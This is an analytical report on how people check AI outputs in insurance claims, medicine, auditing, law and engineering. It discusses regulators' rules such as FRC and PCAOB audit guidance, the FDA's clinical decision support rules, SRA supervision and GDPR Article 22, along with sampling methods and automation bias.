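Appeals and complaints reveal some errors, but only when the person affected notices and has the energy to object. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and a patient who paid the bill instead would leave no sign that the denial was a mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. Cigna denied his first appeal because he had no previous record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned that decision seven months after the test.

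Independent doctors could provide better evidence by reviewing the full medical records for a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, without knowing what Cigna decided. The share of claims they would have paid is an estimate of the error rate. Comparing it with the error rate of the software's original recommendations would show whether Cigna's doctors had improved them. Where no one can establish the right answer afterwards, planted errors can test whether reviewers improve the software's recommendations.

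Records of disagreement between experts and AI are useful when they include the outcome. PRAIM's radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, which is good evidence that they weren't just accepting them, but doesn't show that the rejections were correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out by following the women whose alerts were rejected for two to three years.

### Time saved once someone checks the work

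Claims about the time AI saves often leave out the time spent on review. When OpenAI announced its GDPval benchmark in 2025, it said frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But according to Lijo, the GDPval paper put GPT-5's speedup at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures.

A simple calculation explains the gap. The 3.6-fold limit implies that reviewing a draft takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand. Suppose 38.5% of drafts pass. If the expert does the task herself whenever a draft fails, she spends 28% of the original time on review and another 61.5% on redoing the failures, for a total of 89% and a speedup of 1.12 times. If she instead requests new drafts until one passes, she reviews 2.6 drafts on average, which takes 72% of the original time, a speedup of 1.39 times.

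GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones should pass more often. If 90% of outputs passed, review took the same time, and experts did the failed tasks by hand, the speedup would be about 2.6 times. To get past the 3.6-fold limit, a firm would have to make review faster or skip it.

A firm that records only the hours its experts work can easily mistake skipped review for efficiency. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used AI on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. These consultants finished faster than those without AI, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

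### Sampling what the software rejected

Lawyers have faced a similar problem for more than a decade. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and may have millions to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, and software uses those labels to predict which of the others are relevant. Lawyers may never read the documents the software ranks lowest.

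American courts came to accept this partly because lawyers could test the rejected documents. In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the New York judge Andrew Peck approved a plan under which lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had discarded. By 2015 he described it as settled law that courts would let a party use such software if it wanted to. The law requires only a reasonable search, and a search by human readers would not be perfect either.

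The auditor skips this check when she opens only the 12 contracts on the model's list. But a low error rate among rejected documents can be misleading, because there are so many of them. Suppose the software rejects 900,000 documents, and 12 in a sample of 2,400 turn out to be relevant. That 0.5% rate implies about 4,500 missed documents. The search caught 91% of all relevant documents if the lawyers have already found 45,500, but only 55% if they have found 5,500.

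Technology-assisted review suits litigation because both sides can negotiate the method in advance and argue about the results. A lawyer who follows an agreed protocol can also explain to a judge how she searched and how much she probably missed. In the lawsuit against Cigna, for example, both sides agreed to use the same protocol as in the Connecticut case, and by August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, some of them through that process.

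She still can't say which documents she missed. That may be acceptable when the missing documents mostly repeat what the others contain, but a single email can decide a case. The auditor has the same difficulty, because she signs one company's accounts and one large lease could make them wrong. She could reduce the risk by reading every contract above a certain value and sampling the rest.

### Working without the software again

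The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

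A fall of six percentage points is large for such a short period, and the doctors were experienced. But only 19 doctors took part, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The results also don't show whether the doctors lost skill or just changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for the software to highlight something may search less carefully without it, and might recover within days once she notices.

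*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review whose searches ran to August 2026, classifies this kind of evidence as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Its main findings rest on nine primary studies, and only the Polish one tests whether doctors keep their skill, so the question remains open. A more convincing study would randomly assign doctors to several months of work with or without AI, then have all of them search the same recorded examinations unaided.

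There is stronger evidence that the software helps while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058 patients in which the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Many of the extra growths were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer. Even so, doctors at a hospital whose software nearly always works could lose some unaided skill and still find more adenomas overall. The loss matters most when the software fails or the doctor has to notice something it did not highlight.

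MASAI offers a clue about how to preserve skill, although it was not designed to test this. Its 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they kept practising unaided reading. The detection rate in the control group was 5.1 per 1,000 among roughly the first 40,000 women and about 4.6 among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A clinic that used the same software in every session would lose both that regular practice and the comparison that could reveal a decline in skill.

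### What reviewers say about the work

Records of decisions don't show how people experience the job. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, two information-management researchers in New Zealand, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry. It describes a division between "creators", who use AI to produce reports even on subjects they know little about, and expert "reviewers", who have to make the reports usable. A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and a reviewer may then spend hours correcting it.

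According to Tate and Yang, the creator used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and those shares have now reversed. A report can still take less time overall. If the creator's time on a report fell from 40 hours to one while the reviewer's stayed at ten, the report would take 39 fewer hours. But if the creator used those hours to write more reports, the reviewer's queue would grow.

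Some reviewers said they sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up. The organisations interviewed also reported burnout and high turnover among experts. If those experts leave, less experienced staff may replace them and approve the work more readily. One senior manager planned to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months, which would leave fewer people to check a growing amount of work.

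These are accounts from a panel and a few organisations, so they can't show how common the problem is. The 80% and 20% figures are impressions, not measured times. The survey of co-workers mentioned earlier covers more people but also relies on what they chose to report.

People are often wrong about how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the developers' mistake is a reason not to calculate time savings from a questionnaire. A reviewer's estimate of how many errors she misses is likely to be even less reliable, because she never saw them.

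Reviewers report more reliably on things they know directly and a time log wouldn't record, such as whether they had the source documents, whether anyone would have supported them in rejecting a report, and which checks they drop when they are busy. If several reviewers say they no longer open the contracts missing from the AI's list, the firm knows which contracts to sample. It also learns, before anything goes wrong, that it has been asking reviewers to sign for work they had no time to check.

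## Rules for auditors: which checks a person must still make

The FRC guidance of March 2026, on which the lease example is based, applies existing auditing rules to generative AI and to agentic systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls it the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator and says it codifies good practice rather than responding to audit failures. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the guidance creates no new auditing standards. Firms decide for themselves how much checking each tool needs.

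### Three risks

The first risk is deficient output, which may contain invented or distorted information, omissions, bad reasoning or contradictions. The person who wrote the instructions can also be at fault. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls (its safeguards against error and fraud) one at a time and then combine the results. The tool follows the instructions but does not check for a weakness that several controls share, so its overall assessment may be too favourable.

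An auditor can also misuse a sound output, for example by treating an AI's risk assessment as the conclusion when the firm meant it to inform the auditor's judgement.

The third is a non-compliant methodology, where the tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but the audit falls short of the standards because the firm asked for too little. For instance, a tool might examine every transaction but provide weaker evidence about each one than traditional testing would. A firm that overlooks this will overestimate the strength of its evidence. An individual reviewer is unlikely to catch the mistake, because she has done everything the firm told her to.

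### Four safeguards

A firm can reduce the risk of deficient output in four ways. It can design the system well, for instance by splitting a complicated task into steps. It can certify the tool, mainly by testing it on ordinary and unusual cases before release and again after significant changes. It can train staff and restrict when and how they use the tool. And it can have people review the final output or oversee the intermediate steps.

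The FRC lets firms rely less on one safeguard if they rely more on another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm's tests are a less reliable guide to the results, so the auditors may need to review those results more thoroughly. If reviewers can't reliably spot a tool's mistakes, the firm may need stricter rules about its use. A firm may even accept a tool that makes more mistakes, provided the procedure as a whole leaves a lower risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives.

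Relying on testing makes economic sense because a firm can test a tool once and use it on hundreds of audits, while it pays for review every time. But testing can't fully replace review. Tests on other companies' contracts won't show whether the conversion software dropped the annexes from this client's files. During a pilot, audit teams often carry out the whole traditional procedure alongside the AI. This re-performance lets the firm compare the results directly.

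The trade also works only if firms measure how well their tools perform. In June 2025 the FRC found that the six largest UK firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality, according to Slashdot's *Big Accounting Firms Fail To Track AI Impact on Audit Quality*. KPMG UK told the Financial Times that it carefully monitored the adoption of its tools but that quantifying their impact was subjective. The regulator said firms had begun to modernise their oversight since its review started. Auditors may use a tool on every audit without noticing what it misses, so high adoption does not justify less review.

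### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

Auditors read board minutes to learn about risks such as a lawsuit or a dispute with a lender. In the FRC's first detailed example, software divides the minutes into labelled passages. A language model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes that appear only across several meetings, and combines the results. The audit firm prompts the model to include anything it is unsure about and to cite a passage for every point. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and in different industries.

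The auditor must still read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She looks more closely at the cited passages behind anything that surprises her or affects her view of the company's risks. The hypothetical firm considered whether a more complex system might let her skip the reading. It doubted that current models would be consistent enough, and judged that having her read the minutes was a more efficient way to be confident in the summary.

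The tool therefore guides her reading but doesn't replace it, so it may save little time. It could still be useful if it points out something she would have missed, such as a loan problem that gets one sentence at each of four meetings.

Even if the summary was poor, the partner can truthfully say that someone who understands the company read all the minutes. She knows less about how carefully that person read them. An auditor who has just read a fluent summary may skim the minutes for confirmation, and the example includes no instruction to read the minutes first. Given the evidence on anchoring, the auditor could read the minutes of one or two meetings before opening the summary, then check whether it includes what she noticed.

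### Contract selection: nobody checks each classification

In the second example, from the FRC, an AI tool selects which customer contracts auditors will test when they check a company's revenue. Under accounting rules, when a company can record revenue depends on what it has promised its customers, so auditors test a selection of contracts, often those most likely to cause problems.

The model searches every contract for signs of risk. Some signs are simple facts, such as a refund clause or a very long term. Others need interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually, and the model evaluates each with a separate prompt. The software then calculates a risk score for each contract and selects those above a threshold. The auditor performs substantive testing on the selected contracts, checking the recorded revenue against evidence.

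The auditor checks only that the tool's overall result fits what she knows about the company, and nobody reviews whether it classified each contract correctly. Most of the firm's confidence comes from testing the tool beforehand on contracts from different sectors, contracts that use different terms for the same thing, and some that are deliberately ambiguous. The tool also refers a question to the auditor when its confidence about what to extract or how to evaluate it is low. While testing the selected contracts, she must also watch for signs that the tool is sorting them badly.

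To set the threshold, the firm decides how much assurance it needs about revenue, subtracts what other procedures will provide, and considers how thoroughly auditors will test each selected contract. This determines how reliably the selection must catch risky contracts. A lower threshold selects more contracts and so misses fewer risky ones. The FRC gives no numbers for any of this, so two careful firms could choose quite different thresholds.

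### What happens to a contract the tool passes over

Suppose a company has 600 contracts and has recorded revenue wrongly on 30 of them. The tool selects 60 contracts, including 24 of those 30. A random selection of 60 would include only three of them on average, so the tool is much better at finding errors. But the other six errors are among the 540 contracts it did not select. One of those six contracts pays the company a bonus described as an "uplift", a word the prompt writers did not anticipate.

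All the safeguards could miss this contract. The model didn't identify the clause as relevant, so its output doesn't mark the clause as uncertain. The contract's score is low, so the auditor doesn't test it, and the selection as a whole looks sensible. She might still discover the problem if one of the selected contracts also has an "uplift" clause and she notices that the tool missed it. Another audit procedure might also expose the error. The FRC warns auditors not to assume they have no responsibilities for unselected contracts, but its example does not require them to open any.

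If she also read 60 of the other 540 contracts, chosen at random, she would have a 51% chance of seeing at least one of the six. That is a lot of extra reading for an even chance, but the random sample would also let her estimate how many of the 540 are wrong. She can't estimate that from the 60 contracts already selected for their risk, because auditing standards don't let auditors project results from such items onto the rest of the population. If 24 of those 60 are wrong, she can't conclude that 40% of the others are wrong, or that the others are fine.

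An auditor who selects contracts by hand also leaves most of them unread and misses some risky ones, and an audit aims for reasonable assurance, not certainty. The tool may well do better. But if it overlooks the word "uplift", it can repeat that mistake on every audit that uses it, whereas an auditor's oversight affects one client.

The partner can truthfully say that the firm tested the tool, that this audit met the firm's conditions for using it, and that her team tested the selected contracts and saw nothing to suggest the selection was faulty. She can't say that a person judged the other 540 contracts to be low-risk. If the firm's tests were good, she can defend the procedure, but she may have to rely on the firm's assurance that they were.

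### Who answers for the tool

UK rules make the firm responsible for its system of quality management and the engagement partner responsible for the quality of each audit. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* stresses that both remain fully responsible when they use AI. *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*, in Scottish Financial News, quotes Mark Babington of the FRC as saying "You can't blame it on the box." He said that audit partners, not the developers of an AI system, are accountable.

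That settles who faces the penalty, but not whether they had control. In the contract example, a central team chooses the model, writes the prompts and sets the threshold. The partner has real control if she can decline to use the tool, test more contracts or sample those the tool did not select. If the firm's methodology or her budget prevents her from doing any of these, the firm should bear most of the blame for a missed contract. The FRC names both firms and "Responsible Individuals" (the people authorised to sign UK audit reports) as accountable, but does not say how to divide the blame between them.

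### The American test: could an outsider follow the file?

The PCAOB has no AI standard, and its existing standards apply to AI-assisted work as to any other. Its supervision standard, described earlier, covers how a partner should review a team's work. Its documentation standard, AS 1215, requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

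The board-minutes procedure should pass this test fairly easily. The outsider can see who read the minutes and what they concluded, and can compare the summary with the minutes if the file contains both.

The contract procedure is harder to document. The FRC asks the auditor to record that she used the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected, the signs of risk in each and the tests she performed. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally. An outsider could follow the testing of the 60 selected contracts from the auditor's file, but would need the contract's score, the threshold, the prompts and the model version to understand why the tool did not select the one with the "uplift" clause. Running the tool again might not help, because a model can give a different answer the second time.

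AS 1215 lets a firm keep general records, such as those on staff training, in a central store if the audit file refers to them. Matters specific to one audit belong in that audit's file. By that logic, a firm could keep the tool's test results centrally but should save the scores for all 600 contracts in the audit's file. The standard also requires the file to include information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions on significant issues, so an auditor who overrules the tool's warning about a serious problem can't delete that warning.

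A complete file doesn't prove that anyone thought about its contents. A note explaining why the reviewer rejected a model's suggestion is better evidence than a recorded click on "approve", because she had to look at the suggestion to write the note.

### What American officials have said

In July 2024, PCAOB staff published a report on generative AI, based partly on interviews with the US members of the global audit networks and several other firms. Firms were then using it mainly for administration and research, and they told the staff that people remained responsible for the results. That report is now out of date, because in April 2026 EY began giving AI agents to its audit teams worldwide. EY plans to use them in every step of an audit within two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026).

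Official guidance has moved more slowly. In late 2025, PCAOB staff published examples of how to evaluate the reliability of electronic information, according to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants. *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff have also opened a process through which firms can ask how the standards apply. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to make accounting stronger but says it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The American Institute of CPAs, the main US professional body, has published a practice aid that covers auditors' use of AI and the risks when the companies they audit use it (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

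### Steps reserved to a person

The American standard AS 1215 refers to the "person" who reviewed the work, so a firm could not reasonably name an AI model in the file as the reviewer. The FRC recommends having one model check another's output in some cases, but it counts that check as part of the system's design and treats human review separately.

Other rules are also outdated. AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report mentions older rules that assume auditors test small samples rather than all of a company's data. Audit firms nevertheless mostly believe that existing standards allow them to use AI, according to CalCPA, although the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. A firm that gives a step to an AI agent may therefore not learn that it broke a rule until an inspector objects.

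The largest firms want the PCAOB to focus more on AI without writing many new rules. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* describes their comments to the board. PwC said that AI should be the board's "foremost priority", and the Big Four generally supported an AI task force. But they warned against AI-specific standards while the technology is changing so fast. Their concern is reasonable, since a rule written for a tool that summarises documents could make little sense for an agent that plans a whole test.

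The FRC says the human auditor is always accountable, but in effect it lets UK firms hand some of the work to software. In its own contract example, software classifies hundreds of contracts with no person checking each one.

Reserving a step for a person protects better against skipped checks, because someone at least has to open the documents, but it can waste time and doesn't ensure careful reading. Relying on accountability lets firms find cheaper ways to be confident, but the threat of a penalty works only if someone discovers the error. In the trial by Liu and Wu described earlier, telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably change their accuracy. Reserving a step is therefore most justified when the documents are fairly short and one omission could change the audit, as with board minutes. It is much harder to justify for thousands of routine contracts.

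A partner at Deloitte, which is building AI audit tools, told CFO Brew that nobody was currently challenging the role of a person in evaluating the main audit evidence, but that this could change as the technology develops.

### QC 1000 and errors that repeat across audits

An audit firm can more easily discover than any one partner that a tool has made the same mistake for 50 clients. The PCAOB's new quality-control standard, QC 1000, gives the firm more of the duty to catch such mistakes. It requires firms to identify risks to the quality of their audits, respond to them and evaluate every year whether their quality-control system works. Testing an AI tool before release would be one such response.

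The PCAOB postponed the standard by a year (PCAOB, 2025) and loosened it in September (PCAOB, 2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved those changes on November 2. The standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.

Several of the changes matter for AI, although the PCAOB did not write them with AI in mind. When a firm finds a deficiency in one audit, it now has to check other audits for similar deficiencies only if the first one led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Missing the "uplift" clause would probably qualify if it left the auditor with too little evidence about revenue. But if the firm decided that other tests had covered the gap, it might not look further, even though another client's audit might not include those tests.

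The PCAOB also dropped a requirement for the largest firms to have an external quality-control function, in which an outsider would have examined their judgements about quality. The outsider could have asked whether a firm's tests justified letting a tool select contracts without a person checking its choices.

The PCAOB also cut how long firms must keep quality-control records from seven years to five, but they must still keep audit files for seven. A firm that treats a tool's test results only as quality-control records might therefore discard them while it still holds the audit files that depend on them. An outsider who opened one of those files in the sixth year could see which contracts the tool selected, but not the evidence that it selected them well. Firms can avoid this by keeping both for seven years.

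### What inspections have found

Neither the FRC nor the PCAOB appears to have published an inspection finding specifically about AI-assisted work. This is only weak evidence that such work is sound, because inspectors look at a limited number of audits and can report that an auditor tested revenue badly without naming the software used to choose the contracts.

Recent American inspection results can't settle the question either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the improvement in the reports published in August 2026 "astonishing" and asks whether to believe it. KPMG's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 13%. But the results do not reflect the generative and agentic tools that EY introduced in 2026, so we can learn little from them about EY's newest way of working.

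Better evidence may come from regulators who examine the tools directly. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, made AI tools in audits a supervision priority for 2026 after publishing 12 "building blocks" for controlling them, according to AB magazine. Inspectors could also fully test a sample of contracts that a tool did not flag, which would show how many errors are missed when nobody reviews each classification.

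## Rules in medicine, law, engineering and automated decisions about people

Audit firms largely decide for themselves which parts of an AI's work a person must check. Other fields have different rules. In American medicine, the rules for some software depend on whether a doctor could check its recommendations. Lawyers must check as much as the task requires, and engineers may not put their seal on work they did not direct. When software helps decide who gets a loan or a job, what the law requires depends on whether a person really made the decision.

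### Medicine: could the doctor check it?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include a lot of software. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that help professionals make decisions about patients. Makers of exempt software don't have to follow the rules for devices, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval before selling a product. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

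To qualify, software must pass all four of these tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
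4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth test, the FDA recommends that makers tell the doctor which patients the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and flag any missing or corrupted data. The most important information should come first, so that the doctor isn't overloaded. Makers can use other methods if the doctor can still review the basis for the software's recommendation.

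One program in the FDA's examples lists treatments for kidney failure. It passes because it names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and flags any expected information that was missing. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because doctors can't see which parts of the patient's record it used, which factors most influenced its suggestion, or whether its developers tested it on separate data.

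Some of these disclosures are more useful for verification than others. A doctor who sees how a patient matches a guideline can check that recommendation. A description of the training data helps her decide whether to use the software at all, but not whether its recommendation for a particular patient is right.

Software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth test, however much it discloses, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also remains a device, even if it lists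 every reading that triggered it.

Software that analyses images stays regulated because it fails the first test, however easy its output is to check. If a program circles a suspected nodule on a scan, a radiologist can see at once whether there is anything inside the circle, but the program is still a device. Congress wrote this test into the law, and the FDA offers little defence of it beyond saying that it has regulated such products for many years. A better argument is that the radiologist can easily check what the software circled, but has to read the whole scan to know that it missed nothing.

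The boundary can still look arbitrary. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can avoid regulation, but one that measures a nodule can't. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a series of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern, even though a doctor could easily look at the graph. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

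In effect, the law treats a doctor's review as a substitute for the regulator's. It exempts a program if doctors can check its recommendations. If they can't, the FDA may review the maker's evidence before the program goes on sale. The exemption depends on what the maker intends and discloses, and nobody has to prove that doctors do the checking. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. In the Microsoft experiments described earlier, a clearer display did not help people catch more errors. A program could therefore avoid the FDA's scrutiny even if doctors rarely check its recommendations.

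### Law: as much checking as the task needs

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules, which most states have adapted into their own, so it is influential but not binding. According to the opinion, how much a lawyer should check AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas, for example, may need to check less, especially if she has good reason from experience to rely on the tool.

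One of the ABA's examples, similar to the auditor's list of leases, is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She may not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. The ABA does not say how large that set should be. If she tests 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%, which would still allow nearly 60 bad summaries in 1,000. That may be fine for a first look at a company's contracts, but not if one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

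Lawyers can't rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do anything else that needs a lawyer's personal judgement. They must also review what they submit to a court, including the legal analysis and citations. The ABA says that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for time spent reviewing an AI's draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. This gives them a stronger incentive to check than most reviewers have, although clients may object to paying for that time.

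Later English rules are stricter about court documents. In August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), after receiving 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing in a year. Under the notice, solicitors should be sure that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports their argument. For other work, the SRA asks for "a proportionate, risk-based approach".

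Citations are worth treating separately. Checking that a case exists takes a minute or two and little skill, so there is no good reason to check only a sample. A solicitor also needs to check that the case supports her argument, which takes longer because someone has to read it and understand the dispute.

### Garfield: from every document to a sample

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield, the first purely AI-based law firm it had approved. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim, and can also prepare trial documents.

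The SRA approved Garfield after eight months of discussions. The system can't propose case law, which removes one common source of invented material. It takes each step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.

The client's approval is a check on the facts. A plumber, for example, knows whether an invoice was for £900 and whether the customer complained about the work. But he probably doesn't know whether the legal deadline for claiming has passed, which Garfield also assesses. His approval is therefore no evidence that the legal assessment is correct, and someone at the firm has to check it.

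At first, Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded Garfield, checked all of its outputs himself, he told the Law Gazette. The newspaper pointed out that this would not be viable if the business grew quickly. Young told Legal Futures that he planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the system.

Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that clients had started more than 600 claims by July 2026, or roughly ten a week. If each claim produced six documents and each document took five minutes to read, Young could still check everything in about five hours a week. The case for sampling depends on growth that may come later. Garfield does not appear to have said publicly whether it has started sampling or how it chooses what to read.

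In litigation, the other side also has an incentive to look for mistakes. In Garfield's first reported court victory, a freelance consultant recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. The AI drafted four witness statements and prepared the trial documents, and a human barrister argued the case. But few small debts reach a trial. A debtor who receives a formal letter may pay a claim that was past the legal time limit, and neither Garfield nor its client would learn of the mistake.

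### When a solicitor can sample

The SRA's general rules on supervision suggest when Garfield's plan would be acceptable. According to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), the SRA updated them in June 2026, after the Court of Appeal ruled that unqualified staff may carry out litigation tasks if a qualified person directs and controls the work. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, a supervisor may need some awareness of every file when the work is high-risk, but a small sample can be enough for low-risk, standardised work. The sample must include work that nobody asked the supervisor to look at. If a firm handles so much high-risk work that its supervisors can see only a little of it, the SRA says it needs more supervisors.

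Debt letters seem to fit the low-risk category, but one of the SRA's fictional cases shows how sampling could fail even for low-risk work. A team of paralegals uses a template to advise clients about leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise they should read the leases as well. The supervising partner checks none of the advice, and the mistake continues for more than five years.

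The mistake was in every letter about the new terms, so a sample would have included it almost immediately. But the letters matched the template, so a partner would have had to check them against a lease to find it. Similarly, a solicitor who samples Garfield's letters needs to read the invoice and contract behind each one, because a clear, well-written letter can still claim the wrong amount.

The supervision rules also assume that the supervisor can talk to the person who did the work. The SRA says supervision should always include some direct discussion, and it advises staff to raise problems early and admit when they need help. In a section on AI, it asks for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" but does not say what should replace this discussion.

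### Engineering: directing the work from the start

Licensed engineers in the United States put a personal seal on plans to show that they take responsibility for them. They may seal only work that was under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being actively engaged "from conception to completion" and making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not count. Read literally, this definition rules out the usual arrangement in which an AI drafts and an expert checks.

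NSPE's ethics board applied the definition to a case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer has two jobs at the same site, writing a report on groundwater contamination and designing changes to the infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer uses AI for both jobs. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that some dimensions in the plans don't line up and that safety features required by local regulations are missing.

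The board accepted the engineer's review of the report, comparing it to checking an intern's draft, but found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans. It also criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The decision is hard to reconcile with the definition, because an AI wrote the first draft in both cases and the main difference was how carefully the engineer checked it. One possible answer is that the engineer knew the site, gathered the information for the report and refined the prompts, and so had taken part before the draft existed.

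The board's comparison of AI to an intern shows how an engineer can apply the rule in practice. She gives an intern guidelines and constraints before the work starts, then challenges the proposed solution until she understands it, and she can do the same with an AI. For example, if she lists the safety features that local regulations require before she asks for a design, she can check the plans against that list and notice what is missing. The auditor's note of the leases she expects to find works the same way.

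This argument is older than generative AI. The board has long accepted new tools, provided the engineer could already do the job. In 1990 it decided that engineers could seal plans made with computer-aided design. In 1998 it considered an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to let people design a highway by pointing and clicking, even if they had never designed one. It ruled that it was unethical for an engineer to rely on such a product to offer services outside their experience.

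Under the North Carolina engineering licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an engineer who uses AI must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer must also control the input data, take part in reviewing the work while it is in progress, and keep records of the inputs, outputs and checks.

The board requires engineers to be able to redo the work, but not to redo it every time. That addresses Lisanne Bainbridge's worry that people can't supervise a task they no longer know how to do. But an engineer who last sized a beam by hand ten years ago might sincerely believe she still could, and the board does not ask her to prove it. The rule is also hard to apply when an AI compares 50,000 possible designs and recommends one. The engineer can check with ordinary calculations that the chosen design is safe, but she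 can't repeat the search to confirm it was the best.

European engineers have looser guidance. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) stresses that engineers remain responsible for the final decision and must hold AI-assisted work to the usual ethical and safety standards. An engineer could follow this guidance by carefully reviewing a finished design, but that would not meet the American definition of responsible charge.

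### Decisions about people: who really decided?

The rules described so far protect clients, patients and the public by regulating professionals or their tools. Data-protection law also gives rights to the person a decision is about. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, such as the automatic refusal of a loan.

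A decision can still count as solely automated if an employee merely rubber-stamps whatever the software recommends, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explained in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up the recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it.

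The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave her only general information, saying that the details were a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

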